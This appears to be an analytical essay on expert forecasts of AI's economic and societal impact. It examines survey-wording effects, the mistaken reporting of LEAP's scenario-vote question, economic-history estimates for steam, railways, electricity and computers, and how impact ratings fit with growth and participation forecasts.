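Wording can also move dates by decades. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2025). They asked 1,714 of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and another 774 when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions were about what would be feasible, whether or not anybody adopted it.

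Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The table shows the year when the average curve reaches 50%, along with the results of two earlier rounds.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

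The gap is odd because a job consists of tasks. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply, it is hard to see why any occupation would take another 69 years to automate. Grace and colleagues were surprised too, and don't know the cause. They point out that only the task question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The occupation question also came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and about a job that would be among the last to be automated. Having just thought about such a hard job, people may well give a later date for all occupations. Or they may think a job includes things that no list of tasks covers, such as taking responsibility when something goes wrong, in which case the two questions mean different things.

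In the same survey, Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own field had covered since they joined it, and extended that pace into the future. The median result was 19 years, much closer to the 24 for every task than to the 93 for every occupation. The calculation ignores any speeding up, but it suggests that the answers to the occupation question are the unusual ones.

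Wording changed the answer about five times as much as a very eventful year did. ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, and the predicted date for every task moved 13 years earlier. Anyone who compared the 2022 answer about tasks (2060) with the 2023 answer about occupations (2116) would conclude that researchers had become much more doubtful about AI, when they had become less doubtful on both questions.

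### Fixing the year or fixing the probability

Grace and colleagues ran a cleaner test in the same survey. They randomly assigned half of the respondents to estimate the probability that machines would reach a milestone within a given number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. The other half estimated how many years it would take for that probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%.

Both versions ask for points on the same curve, so they should give about the same date. But the 50% point for machines doing every task was 34 years away with fixed years and 17 years away with fixed probabilities. Fixed years also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. The numbers in the question may influence the answers. Respondents who see "50 years" may come to think of half a century as a normal time to wait, while those asked when the chance will reach 90% may infer that the thing will almost certainly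 happen. The date in the table is 24 years away because Grace and colleagues combine the two groups in their main results.

LEAP's impact question fixes the year at 2040. If the same bias affects it, the panel would have seemed to expect a bigger impact sooner had FRI fixed the probability and asked for the year. In 2026 the experts gave a 35% chance that AI would reach level 9 or 10 by the end of 2040. FRI could easily test for the bias by asking half of the panel for the year by which that chance will reach 35%. If the format makes no difference, their average answer should be close to 2040. Connacher Murphy, the LEAP paper's lead author, has written that the survey includes tests of framing and that FRI will share more about them, so FRI may already have evidence on this.

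Many smaller changes in form make little difference. Grace and colleagues asked three groups different versions of a question about human extinction, and the share giving a probability above 10% ranged from 41% to 51%. The 51% came from a version about extinction or permanent disempowerment caused by humans losing control of AI. A broader version, which covered the same outcomes from any advances in AI, got 47%. The broader version should logically score at least as high, but a four-point gap between groups of this size could easily be chance. In *Forecasting the Results of Experiments*, researchers collected predictions for three development economics studies and randomly varied four features, including the units, the size of the reference values and whether people typed a number or moved a slider. These changes mostly had little effect on the predictions. But swapping a slider for a text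 box is a much smaller change than swapping percentages for 1-in-X odds, and people may find the results of particular experiments easier to judge than the probability of human extinction.

### A forecast about votes

FRI had more trouble with LEAP's question about slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030, because it was hard to know what the answers meant. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer, writes Pulitzer-worthy novels and independently develops new cures for cancer. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant but doesn't transform society. FRI asked panelists what percentage of the LEAP panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened.

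The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. Murphy and colleagues first reported these answers as the chances of rapid and slow progress. Yarrow Bouchard, who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed that this was a mistake, and titotal, who wrote the forum post mentioned earlier, explained it in detail.

The error is to confuse the chance that progress will be rapid, the chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice, and the share of panelists who will choose it. FRI asked for the share, but a footnote in the report described it as a probability that panelists would choose a scenario.

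In titotal's example, a panelist believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, she thinks the panel is 90% likely to recognise it. If it doesn't, she thinks there is a 20% chance that the panel will choose "rapid" anyway. Her probability that the panel will choose it is then:

0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.207 + 0.154 = 0.361

She puts the chance of rapid progress at 23%, but her honest answer about whether the panel will choose it is 36%. Even if she thinks the panel has the same 10% chance of being wrong either way, she should answer 28%, because she thinks progress probably won't be rapid, and in that case a panel error means choosing rapid progress. At high levels of belief, the answer is lower than the belief. With the original error rates, someone who was 95% sure of rapid progress should give the panel only an 86.5% chance of choosing it.

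### The best answer depends on the scoring

A question that asks panelists to predict the share of votes can also force them to give a single number when they expect one of two very different results. In titotal's hypothetical panel of 57 people, 49 would choose "rapid" if progress was rapid, but only 13 would if it wasn't.

If FRI scores her by the squared distance between her answer and the result, her best answer is the probability-weighted average, which is 0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 13 = 21.3 people, or 37% of the panel. If it scores her by the plain distance, her best answer is the median, 13 people, or 23%. (The post gives 20 and 11 people, which are slightly too low for its own figures.) The table shows the penalty she should expect for each answer, in whole people.

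| Her answer | Expected squared error | Expected plain error |
|---|---|---|
| 13 people (23%) | 298 | 8.3 |
| 21 people (37%) | 230 | 12.6 |

According to titotal, FRI uses the squared error, so a careful panelist with a 23% belief should have answered 37%. Under the other rule, her answer would have matched her belief only by coincidence, because she would answer 13 people (23%) whether she gave rapid progress a 1% or a 49% chance, and 49 people once her belief passed 50%.

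The experts' average answer of 23% could therefore reflect very different beliefs. If they all expected the panel to behave as in titotal's example, their average belief in rapid progress would be only 0.3%, because 13 votes out of 57 are already 22.8%. If they expected the panel to be unanimous and right, their average belief would be 23%. If they expected 50% of the panel to choose "rapid" when progress was rapid and 5% to choose it otherwise, their average belief would be 40%, since 0.40 × 0.50 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.23.

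These calculations assume that panelists answered the question FRI asked, but many probably didn't. The question runs to three and a half pages, mostly describing the scenarios, with no reminder at the end that panelists are predicting votes. One superforecaster, David Mathers, said on the forum that he had misread it. FRI had dropped another question, about students' use of AI, because so many people misunderstood it. The report's original wording was accurate for panelists who simply gave their probability of rapid progress. Nobody can tell how many did, so no formula can convert the 23% back into what panelists believed.

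### When the slow scenario is already fast

Bouchard also objected to the scenarios themselves. In the slow one, household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by the end of 2030, although more slowly than most people and with occasional help. In a comment on titotal's post, Bouchard put the chance of all the slow scenario's capabilities arriving by then at well below 1 in 1,000. Forecasters on the public site Metaculus expected a reliable, general household robot in mid-2032, and an optimistic analyst at the investment bank Morgan Stanley thought a humanoid robot for household chores was about a decade away. AI's progress in software since then has weakened the objection for computer work, so it now applies mainly to the robots.

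A label such as "slow" also shows panelists what FRI considers normal. Someone who expected modest progress might read the slow scenario, conclude that her view was extreme, and predict more votes for the moderate one. The 28% for slow progress could therefore have been higher with different labels. Wording can also affect ratings on the impact scale, where people can interpret the verbal anchors differently.

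FRI replied that panelists were choosing the best match, so anyone who expected even less progress than the slow scenario described could still choose it. Some respondents had told FRI that the slow scenario had already arrived. This defence works for the vote, but it means that "slow" covers everything from complete stagnation to dishwashing robots, much as level 10 covers everything from a golden age to extinction. Bouchard also pointed out that the report had left out the words "best matching" when it gave the results, and FRI agreed to restore them. A fourth scenario, in which AI in 2030 can do little more than it could in 2025, would separate near-stagnation from slow progress.

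### Scoring a subjective question

After titotal contacted FRI, FRI corrected the three passages describing the result. The report now states that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario, and FRI made the same change to *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the survey. The corrected sentence is accurate, but it reports how experts expect the panel to vote, when most readers wanted a forecast of AI.

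FRI still defends the design. People in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, and a vote gives FRI a result against which to score the forecasts. Murphy calls this "intersubjective resolution", or letting a group's judgment settle a question that has no objective answer, and notes that it allows FRI to pay for accuracy. Karger adds that it is useful to separate a person's view from the panel's, because a panelist who will call any future "rapid" can still give a sensible forecast of what his colleagues will choose. Karger also thought the effect on the report was small, because several pieces of evidence support each of its five main findings. titotal mostly accepts this, but replies that only a handful of the 18 questions were about AI progress in general, so readers were likely to pick this one out.

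Some evidence suggests that predicting a group's judgment makes people more accurate. Karger and colleagues divided 1,500 members of the public into three groups of 500 and gave them questions that would soon have answers. One group gave its forecasts without pay, another earned money for being close to the truth, and the third earned money for being close to what superforecasters would say. The two paid groups did about equally well, and both did better than the unpaid one.

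That result may not carry over to LEAP's scenarios. Karger warns that how well the method works depends on whose views people have to predict. People asked to predict a random New Yorker's views on a complicated subject might as well answer 50%. Superforecasters have a record of accuracy on questions with clear answers, but nobody has a record of judging whether AI progress was "moderate". However, the LEAP panel will vote after the event, which should be much easier than forecasting it.

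The impact question, by contrast, asks directly what panelists believe, so its 35% for level 9 or 10 is at least meant to be a probability, but FRI can never score it. FRI could use both designs, as it did in the 2022 tournament. There it asked for each participant's own belief about long-run risks, without payment, and separately paid for accurate predictions of what the superforecasters and experts would say. titotal suggests something similar for LEAP. Panelists would give their own probabilities for the three scenarios, then the probability that each will be the panel's most common choice, and finally the share of the panel they expect to agree with them if progress does turn out to be rapid. The last item would be awkward to score, because somebody would first have to decide whether progress had been rapid. But FRI could score the probabilities for the most common choice with the Brier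 rule it already uses for yes-or-no events.

For the impact question, panelists could keep giving their six current probabilities and add six more for which level the panel will choose most often in 2040. Payment 14 years away would be a weak incentive. FRI could pay within weeks if it instead asked them to predict the panel's current average, but that would reward a panelist for guessing the common opinion, even if she had good reason to think it wrong. FRI would still need the unpaid question to learn her own belief.

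## Can ratings of past technologies be checked against history?

Nobody can check a rating of AI's impact before 2040, but steam, railways, electricity and computers have had decades to take effect, and economic historians have tried to measure how much each raised output. In principle, their estimates could be used to check whether electricity belongs one level above credit cards and one below the Industrial Revolution. In practice, the estimated effects are surprisingly small, and the estimates for railways differ by a factor of nine.

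### Growth accounting

Growth accounting splits economic growth into the part that comes from more work and equipment and the part that comes from using them better. In the usual formula, output per hour grows by m + a × k, where k is the growth of equipment and buildings per hour of work, a is the share of national income that goes to their owners (typically about a third), and m is the growth of total factor productivity (TFP). If output per hour grows by 2% a year and equipment and buildings per hour by 3%, they account for one percentage point of the growth in output (3 × 1/3) and TFP accounts for the other. TFP growth is whatever is left over, so it includes measurement errors as well as better methods.

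Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, isolates one technology's effect by adding up three contributions. The first is the growth of the equipment that embodies the technology, multiplied by the equipment's share of national income. The second is TFP growth in the industries that supply the technology, multiplied by their share of output. The third is spillovers, which are productivity gains elsewhere that the equipment's owners aren't paid for.

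Electricity contributed an estimated 0.56 percentage points a year to growth in US output per person between 1899 and 1929, a little over a quarter of the total. Electric utilities' capital grew by 8.8% a year and earned 2.4% of national income, which gives 0.21 points. Electrical equipment grew by 15.2% a year and earned 0.6%, which gives 0.09. TFP growth adds 0.05 in the utilities and 0.01 in electrical machinery manufacturing, and Crafts puts spillovers at 0.2.

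The table lists this beside the figures for computers and communications and for steam, including railways, from *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003).

| Technology | Period | Contribution to growth (points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| | 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| | 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| | 1850–1870 | 0.38 |
| | 1870–1910 | 0.21 |
| Electricity, US | 1899–1929 | 0.56 |
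| | 1919–1929 only | 0.98 |
| Computers and communications, US | 1974–1990 | 0.69 |
| | 1991–1995 | 0.79 |
| | 1996–2000 | 1.86 |

James Watt patented his steam engine in 1769. On these figures, steam had raised British output per worker by less than 0.2% by 1787, 18 years after the patent, and by about 1% by 1830. LEAP's deadline also comes 18 years after the release of ChatGPT. An economist with perfect data who rated steam's realised impact in 1787 would have had to put it near the bottom of the scale.

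Adding up the years gives about 21 points for steam over a century and a half, 17 for electricity over 30 years and 25 for computers over 27. The largest total is only 1.5 times the smallest, a gap of less than 0.2 levels on a scale with tenfold steps. This fits poorly with a scale that puts the Industrial Revolution a whole level above electricity. The totals don't reliably rank the technologies, because steam was only part of the Industrial Revolution and electricity continued to add to growth after 1929. But a panelist who rated all three the same would have reasonable evidence for doing so.

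### Social saving

Growth accounting credits a technology with everything its equipment produced, even if investors would otherwise have put their money into something nearly as good. Social saving is meant to correct for this by comparing what a job costs with the technology and what it would cost the next best way.

Crafts uses a version of this method to measure the gains from improved steam engines. At 1900 prices, running one horsepower of steam for a year cost £7.9 in 1870 and £4.0 in 1910, when British engines supplied 9.659 million horsepower. The saving was therefore £3.9 × 9.659 million, or about £37.7 million. That was 1.84% of gross domestic product, or about 0.05 percentage points of growth a year over 40 years. The historian G. N. von Tunzelmann had earlier calculated that British national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1% lower without Watt's engine.

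The most famous social saving estimate is Robert Fogel's, from his 1964 book on American railways. Fogel asked how much lower national income would have been in 1890 if Americans had had no long-distance railways and had adapted as well as they could with waterways and wagons. Estimates of this kind put the loss at around 3% of GDP. Fogel concluded that "no single innovation was vital for economic growth in the nineteenth century".

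Later work has made railways look more important. Donaldson and Hornbeck, in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, estimated that removing every railway in 1890 would have cut the value of American farmland by 64%, and that extra canals would have recovered only 13% of the loss. Hornbeck and Martin Rotemberg then looked at manufacturing and put the total loss at 25% of GDP, compared with 2.7% or 3.2% in previous estimates, according to a summary from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute.

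Most of that gap arises because Fogel's method treats extra output as worth about what it costs to make, an assumption that NYU's *Spotlight* on Rotemberg explains. But a factory that charges a markup or can't borrow enough to expand might make stoves for $80 that buyers value at $100. Each extra stove it sells because a railway reaches town then adds $20 to the economy that doesn't appear in the saving on freight. Hornbeck and Rotemberg argue that any widely used technology can have much larger effects when an economy has inefficiencies like these.

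A loss of 25% is about nine times a loss of 2.7%, or almost one level on Silver's scale. Economists' estimates of the impact of the same railways in the same year can therefore differ by a whole level, even with 130 years of hindsight. People rating AI's impact in 2040 will probably be no more precise.

### Why reputations exceed measurements

A technology's effect can't be much bigger than the part of the economy that uses it. In Britain in 1830, more than 60 years after Watt's patent, steam supplied only as much power as water did, and steam engines made up about 1.5% of the capital stock. Even in 1870, mining and cotton textiles used nearly half of all steam power, while farms and most services used hardly any.

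Steam spread slowly partly because it needed other inventions. Newcomen engines, which came before Watt's, burned about 30 pounds of coal per unit of work. Watt's burned 12.5, mid-19th-century high-pressure engines 5, and early 20th-century ones 2. Textile mills couldn't use high pressure economically until engineers built a better boiler in the 1840s. American factories likewise got little from electricity while they kept one central shaft turning all the machines. Once each machine had its own motor, manufacturers could rearrange the whole building, and total factor productivity growth in manufacturing rose from 0.5% a year before 1919 to 5.3% in the 1920s.

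Accounting also hides some of the effect. Chad Syverson, an economist writing for the Economic Innovation Group (2026), describes a "productivity J-curve". Suppose a firm of 100 people takes five of them off production to redesign its work around a new technology. Its measured output falls by 5%, because standard accounts don't count a new way of organising work as output, even if it is valuable. When the redesign later raises sales, the accounts record the whole gain as productivity and ignore the earlier investment. Syverson and two co-authors found that productivity could be understated for well over a decade.

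GDP also misses much of what people get from inventions, such as light to read by in the evening or free email. Comparisons between technologies also depend on price statistics. American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality, counting a machine twice as good at the same price as a price cut, but nobody has done this for steam engines or electrical machinery. Crafts estimates that the adjustment adds nearly 0.2 points a year to the contribution of computers. Without it, computers' early record would be fairly similar to electricity's.

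### An expert comparison made in 2000

In the late 1990s, when American productivity was growing quickly, commentators rated the computer much as experts now rate AI. *Fortune* magazine wrote in 1998 that the chip had changed people's lives "at least as pervasively as the internal-combustion engine or electric motor". Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, disagreed in *Does the 'New Economy' Measure Up to the Great Inventions* (2000). He ranked computers and the internet clearly below five clusters of inventions from 1860 to 1900, including electricity, the car and indoor plumbing. He thought consumers, at least in the southern United States, probably valued air conditioning more than the internet.

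Output per hour grew by 2.82% a year from 1995 to 1999. Gordon judged that 0.54 points of this were temporary, because firms in a boom raise output faster than they hire. The remaining trend of 2.28% was 0.81 points faster than in 1972–95. He attributed 0.19 points of that increase to changes in price statistics and better-qualified workers, 0.33 to investment in computers, and 0.29 to faster progress in making computers. That accounted for the whole increase, leaving none to attribute to computers changing how people worked in other industries.

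Gordon also argued that computers faced unusually steep diminishing returns. The first word processors ended the retyping of whole drafts, but later ones saved him only a few seconds. People had no more hours in the day for the web than for television, and booksellers were building websites mainly to defend themselves against Amazon. He concluded that computers had probably delivered their greatest benefits a decade or more earlier. The economic historian Paul David had forecast the opposite in 1990, arguing that computers, like electric motors, would pay off after a long delay.

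The boom lasted longer than Gordon expected. According to the Economic Innovation Group, productivity grew by nearly 3% a year from 1995 to 2004, so growth after his paper must have been at least as fast as in the four years he studied. But the boom then faded, and growth in the 2010s was about 1.5% a year, almost exactly the pre-1995 trend that his figures imply (2.28 − 0.81 = 1.47). The boom lasted nine years, compared with the roughly 60 years of fast growth that Gordon credits to the great inventions.

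Crafts disagreed with Gordon in 2001. He found that computers had contributed more to growth than steam and at least as much as electricity at a similar stage, and thought the real puzzle was why economists had expected even more. He also suspected that computers had caused a jump in TFP growth outside computer-making, from 0.51 points a year in 1974–95 to 1.13 in 1996–2000. In his updated figures two years later, the comparable rate was only 0.47 for 1996–2001, up from an average of about 0.4 before. The later period is a year longer and the definition may differ slightly, but most of the evidence for a large spillover had disappeared, which strengthened Gordon's argument.

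Gordon has kept to his view. In a 2016 book he put TFP growth at 1.89% a year for 1920–70 and 0.64% for 1970–2014. Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017), in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, challenge his rating of the great inventions. They studied 38 sectors of the American economy and found that the great inventions accounted for just under 40% of TFP growth between 1899 and 1941. Sectors such as construction, farming and food processing sometimes contributed a lot too. If they are right, Gordon may have overrated the great inventions, even if he was correct that the internet fell short of them.

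A quarter of a century later, his comparison has therefore proved partly right. He underestimated how long the boom would last, but he was right that it wouldn't turn into another golden age. Computers rank with electricity by their peak year-on-year contribution, but well below it by how long growth stayed high.

Gordon now has a bet that will be easier to settle. Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, bet him that US productivity growth outside farming would average more than 1.8% a year from the start of 2020 to the end of 2029. Andrew McAfee, Brynjolfsson's business partner, gives the terms in *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* and expects Brynjolfsson to win. Syverson calculates that growth has averaged about 2.2% since mid-2022. Brynjolfsson put it at 2.7% for 2025, according to Fortune (2026). The latest official figure, in the Bureau of Labor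 Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, covers the year to the third quarter of 2026. If growth was 1.5% a year before mid-2022 and stays at 2.2%, the decade's average will be about 2.0% and Gordon will lose.

Even so, the result may be weak evidence about AI. Syverson points out that the acceleration began when AI investment was still small, and that pandemic churn in jobs and new businesses fits the timing better. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* notes that official forecasters are already relying on the optimistic reading. In February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office added an AI productivity gain to its baseline for the first time.

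### How well have technology forecasts done?

Gordon's paper is a single case. Researchers have scored larger numbers of old technology forecasts, but mostly on whether and when an invention arrived. Richard Albright's 2002 study assessed the hundred innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely by 2000. Judges rated about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communications as correct, but fewer than half of those in other fields. In 2013 Shannon Fye and colleagues found that short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones, and that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti reported in 2018 that 1990s forecasts of military technology for 2020 had been quite accurate overall.

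None of the three studies graded how much an invention changed society, so the accuracy of forecasts about the size of an invention's impact is largely unknown. Correctly predicting that an invention will arrive is weak evidence that a forecaster can predict its impact. A forecaster in 1967 could have correctly predicted home computers and been wrong by a factor of ten about how much they would matter. Forecasters can hardly expect to be more precise than historians are in hindsight, so their likely error is at least as large as that of historians, which may be close to a whole level, judging by the railways.

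Researchers could do better by collecting old comparisons like *Fortune*'s and Gordon's, noting when each was made, and scoring them against productivity growth over the following 20 years. The scores would be rough and would leave out anything GDP doesn't measure, but they would show whether experts tend to overrate the newest technology.

### AI measured in electricities

Some economists instead use past technologies to estimate AI's effect on growth. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, note that European productivity growth rose from 1.8% a year in 1899–1913 to 3.1% in 1921–32, which they treat as the effect of electricity. If AI has the same effect, it will add 1.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth over the next decade. If it resembles digital technology in the United States, where growth rose from 1.4% to 2.2%, it will add 0.8 points.

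Aghion and Bunel also tried a method from the economist Daron Acemoglu that doesn't draw on history. It multiplies four fractions: the share of GDP from tasks that AI could affect, the share of those tasks where using it is profitable, the average saving on labour costs, and labour's share of the value produced. Aghion and Bunel's preferred figures give 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068, a gain of 6.8% over ten years, or about 0.68 points a year. Acemoglu's own inputs give 0.07 points a year. When Aghion and Bunel varied the first three fractions across published estimates, they got results from 0.07 to 1.24 points a year.

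The table also includes estimates from Syverson's summary of past booms and from a 2026 talk by Jonathan Haskel of Imperial College London, announced by the research institute MS2Discovery. Haskel extrapolates from recent investment in software and other intangible assets. The last column shows how much higher output would be after ten years with AI than without it.

| Basis of the estimate | Extra growth (points a year) | Gain after ten years |
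|---|---|---|
| Electricity in Europe (Aghion and Bunel) | 1.3 | 14% |
| Digital technology in the US (Aghion and Bunel) | 0.8 | 8% |
| Past technology booms (Syverson) | 1 to 1.5 | 10–16% |
| Software and intangibles (Haskel) | Up to 1.0 in the US, 0.3 in Europe | Up to 10%, 3% |
| Tasks, preferred figures (Aghion and Bunel) | 0.68 | 7% |
| Tasks, Acemoglu's figures | 0.07 | 0.7% |

The estimates based on history are close together partly because economists start by assuming that AI will resemble a past technology such as electricity, which is what LEAP's panelists are trying to judge. The analogy is also imprecise. Crafts's figure for electricity is 0.56 points for 1899–1929, counting only the growth he can trace to electrical equipment and its spillovers. Aghion and Bunel's is 1.3 points, but they count the entire rise in growth, in a different place and period.

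The expected timing of AI's gains also depends on the analogy. Aghion and Bunel say that electricity took about 30 years to raise productivity. They count from the 1990s for AI, when machine learning became prominent, so they expect gains within a few years. Counting from ChatGPT's release instead would put the gains in the early 2050s, after LEAP's deadline. Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* (2026) argues that even the computer analogy is too generous. It expects productivity growth to fall short of the 3% of the late 1990s because AI creates a bottleneck that earlier digital tools largely avoided.

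Others think AI could have a longer-lasting effect than most inventions. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) use the light bulb as an example of an invention that raises growth only while people are still adopting it. Inventions that prompt other inventions, or that improve research as the microscope did, can raise growth for much longer. In a later version (2026), they found suggestive evidence that generative AI does both. Aghion and Bunel leave AI's effect on research out of all their figures because they find it too hard to quantify.

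Suppose AI raises annual growth by one percentage point starting in 2026. If the boost lasts ten years, output ends up about 10% higher and stays there. If it is permanent, output is 22% higher after 20 years and 64% higher after 50. But by 2040, LEAP's deadline, output would be about 10% higher in the first case and 15% in the second, so even a perfect measurement of AI's impact then might not show whether the boost was temporary or permanent.

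## Do the ratings agree with forecasts of measurable effects?

An expert who thinks AI will matter as much as electricity should also expect it to change things economists can measure, such as output and employment. If impact ratings are valid, they should roughly fit similar experts' forecasts of those quantities. A mismatch would suggest that the ratings, the forecasts or both don't mean what they seem to mean, but it wouldn't show which.

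### The 2026 economic survey

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey took eight hours on average, and experts earned $100 an hour. As with LEAP's impact question, prizes were given for good explanations rather than for accurate forecasts. Of 4,866 experts contacted, 147 (3%) finished. The invitation list included every living Nobel laureate in economics, but the final sample includes only two of the well-known economists on that list.

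Participants considered three scenarios, similar to LEAP's, for what AI could do by the end of 2030. Under slow progress, AI handles half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. Under moderate progress, it handles almost all five-day software jobs, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. Under rapid progress, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and cuts years of research to months or days. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as people. Participants were told that regulation or social norms could delay the use of these abilities.

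The table gives the economists' average probability for each scenario and their median forecasts. Labour force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

| AI progress by 2030 | Probability | Growth, 2025–29 | Growth, 2045–49 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 38.6% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 59.2% |
| Moderate | 47.4% | 2.6% | 2.8% | 57.0% |
| Rapid | 14.0% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 55.0% |
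| All things considered | | 2.5% | 2.5% | 58.3% |

The same caution applies to these probabilities as to LEAP's, because participants again predicted which scenario a panel of experts would choose as the best match.

Superforecasters gave rapid progress a 12.6% chance, and the public gave it an 18.1% chance. If it happens, the median AI expert expects growth of 5.3% a year in 2045–49, compared with 4.5% for the median member of the public and 4.0% for the median superforecaster. Economists and AI experts together expect 4.0%.

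Karger and colleagues estimate that AI would cause roughly half of the fall in labor force participation under rapid progress. In that scenario, participation would fall 7 points, from 62% in February 2026 to 55%. Economists expect a fall of 2.8 points even under slow progress, which leaves 4.2 points attributable to AI. Among 270 million Americans aged 16 and over, that is about 11 million people, which they round to 10 million.

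### Is there a contradiction?

Growth of 3.5% would be high but not unprecedented. The US last had a decade of faster growth in 1992–2001, according to a summary of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). Yet in April and May 2026, LEAP's experts gave AI a 35% chance of at least matching the Industrial Revolution's impact by 2040.

The two surveys may differ only because they reached different people, since economists made up 57% of the experts in one and 23% in the other. This can be checked because LEAP's panel also answered a shortened version of the economic survey in February 2026, and Karger and colleagues compare the results. The table shows medians for all experts.

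| | Economic survey | LEAP |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of rapid progress | 10% | 20% |
| Long-run growth, all things considered | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| Long-run growth if progress is rapid | 4.0% | 5.0% |
| Participation in 2050, all things considered | 59.0% | 59.3% |
| Participation in 2050 if progress is rapid | 55.0% | 52.0% |

LEAP's experts thought rapid progress was twice as likely, but their overall growth forecast was almost the same. So the panel that rated AI's impact as equal to or greater than electricity's had predicted growth of 3% about two months earlier.

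The different dates don't do much to reconcile the ratings with the growth forecasts either. The ratings describe 2040, while the economic survey asked about growth in 2045–49, when AI would have had longer to take effect. Growth could peak and fade before 2045, as one economist suggested in a written explanation, and the survey would then miss it. But a superforecaster who answered both surveys and blogs as Bayesian Investor writes in *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026) that LEAP's version of the growth question covered the whole period from 2030 to 2050, so a boom in the 2030s should have raised that forecast.

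A better explanation is that big technologies add less to measured growth than their reputations suggest. The economists' overall forecast for long-run growth is 0.5 points higher than their forecast under slow progress. The difference is also 0.5 points for LEAP's experts (3.0% against 2.5%). Crafts estimated that electricity added 0.56 points a year to growth in the United States, so someone who rates AI an 8 should forecast growth of roughly 2.5% or 3%. Comparing forecasts with the slow scenario probably understates AI's effect, since even that scenario includes quite capable AI.

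Small differences in growth also compound over time. With the economists' figures, output would be about 8% higher in 2040 than under slow progress, and about 13% higher in 2050. Under rapid progress, it would be 23% higher in 2040 and 41% higher in 2050. Karger and colleagues put GDP in 2050 at $54.7 trillion under rapid progress and $43.7 trillion in the all-things-considered forecast. That gap is proportionally about as large as the American economy's growth since 2016.

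The ratings at the top of the scale are harder to reconcile with the forecasts. LEAP's experts expect growth to be 2.5 percentage points higher under rapid progress than under slow progress, a difference of four to five times electricity's contribution to growth. If each level represents ten times the impact of the one below, that is about level 8.7. The median LEAP expert gave a 10% chance to long-run growth above 6.0%, much less than the 35% the panel gave to levels 9 and 10.

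LEAP's forecasts of AI's abilities raise a similar doubt. In the same survey as the 2026 ratings, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when most panelists would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, defined as AI that beats a professional at the 90th percentile on nearly all non-physical work, for at most five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, a 25% chance that it would happen by 2039. Multiplying the two gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. If experts also believe that new technologies take decades to change society, they should give level 9 or above by 2040 a probability well below 20%, not 35%. The ratings look too high unless experts think that AI could match the Industrial Revolution without meeting this demanding definition of AGI.

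Part of the gap exists because the ratings are averages and the growth forecasts are medians, which a minority with extreme expectations barely affects. A quarter of LEAP's industry and policy experts expected growth of at least 11.1% a year under rapid progress. If these people also supplied most of the probability on levels 9 and 10, the two sets of answers are more consistent than they appear from the summary figures. FRI could check this, because many of the same people answered both questions.

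Experts may also be rating effects that American GDP misses. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tenth LEAP survey, experts expected 500,000 deaths a year from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if AI progress was rapid, and 1.65 million if it was slow. Most of those deaths occur in poor countries, so saving more than a million lives a year would barely affect US output, but it would count as an impact on human society. Greater inequality in America might count too. Under rapid progress, the economists expect the richest 10% of households to own 80% of the country's wealth in 2050, the highest share since 1939.

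GDP could also become a poor measure of extreme outcomes. Some participants with high growth forecasts pointed out that statisticians might not count production in space as American, or that the United States might no longer exist. A panelist who assigns some probability to level 10 because AI might take control from people has no obvious way to express that belief as a growth rate.

### What experts disagree about

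Two experts can disagree about growth because one expects more capable AI, or because they expect different effects from the same AI. Tom Cunningham, who compared growth forecasts in 2025, concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by splitting the variance in the forecasts into four parts. They explain the method with two invented forecasters:

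| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of rapid progress | 40% | 10% |
| Expected growth if progress is rapid | 8.0% | 6.0% |
| Expected growth otherwise | 2.0% | 2.4% |

The calculation first combines A's and B's growth forecasts for each scenario, giving more weight to whoever thinks that scenario is more likely. A thinks rapid progress is four times as likely as B does, so combined growth under rapid progress is 0.8 × 8.0 + 0.2 × 6.0 = 7.6%. Without rapid progress, it is 0.4 × 2.0 + 0.6 × 2.4 = 2.24%.

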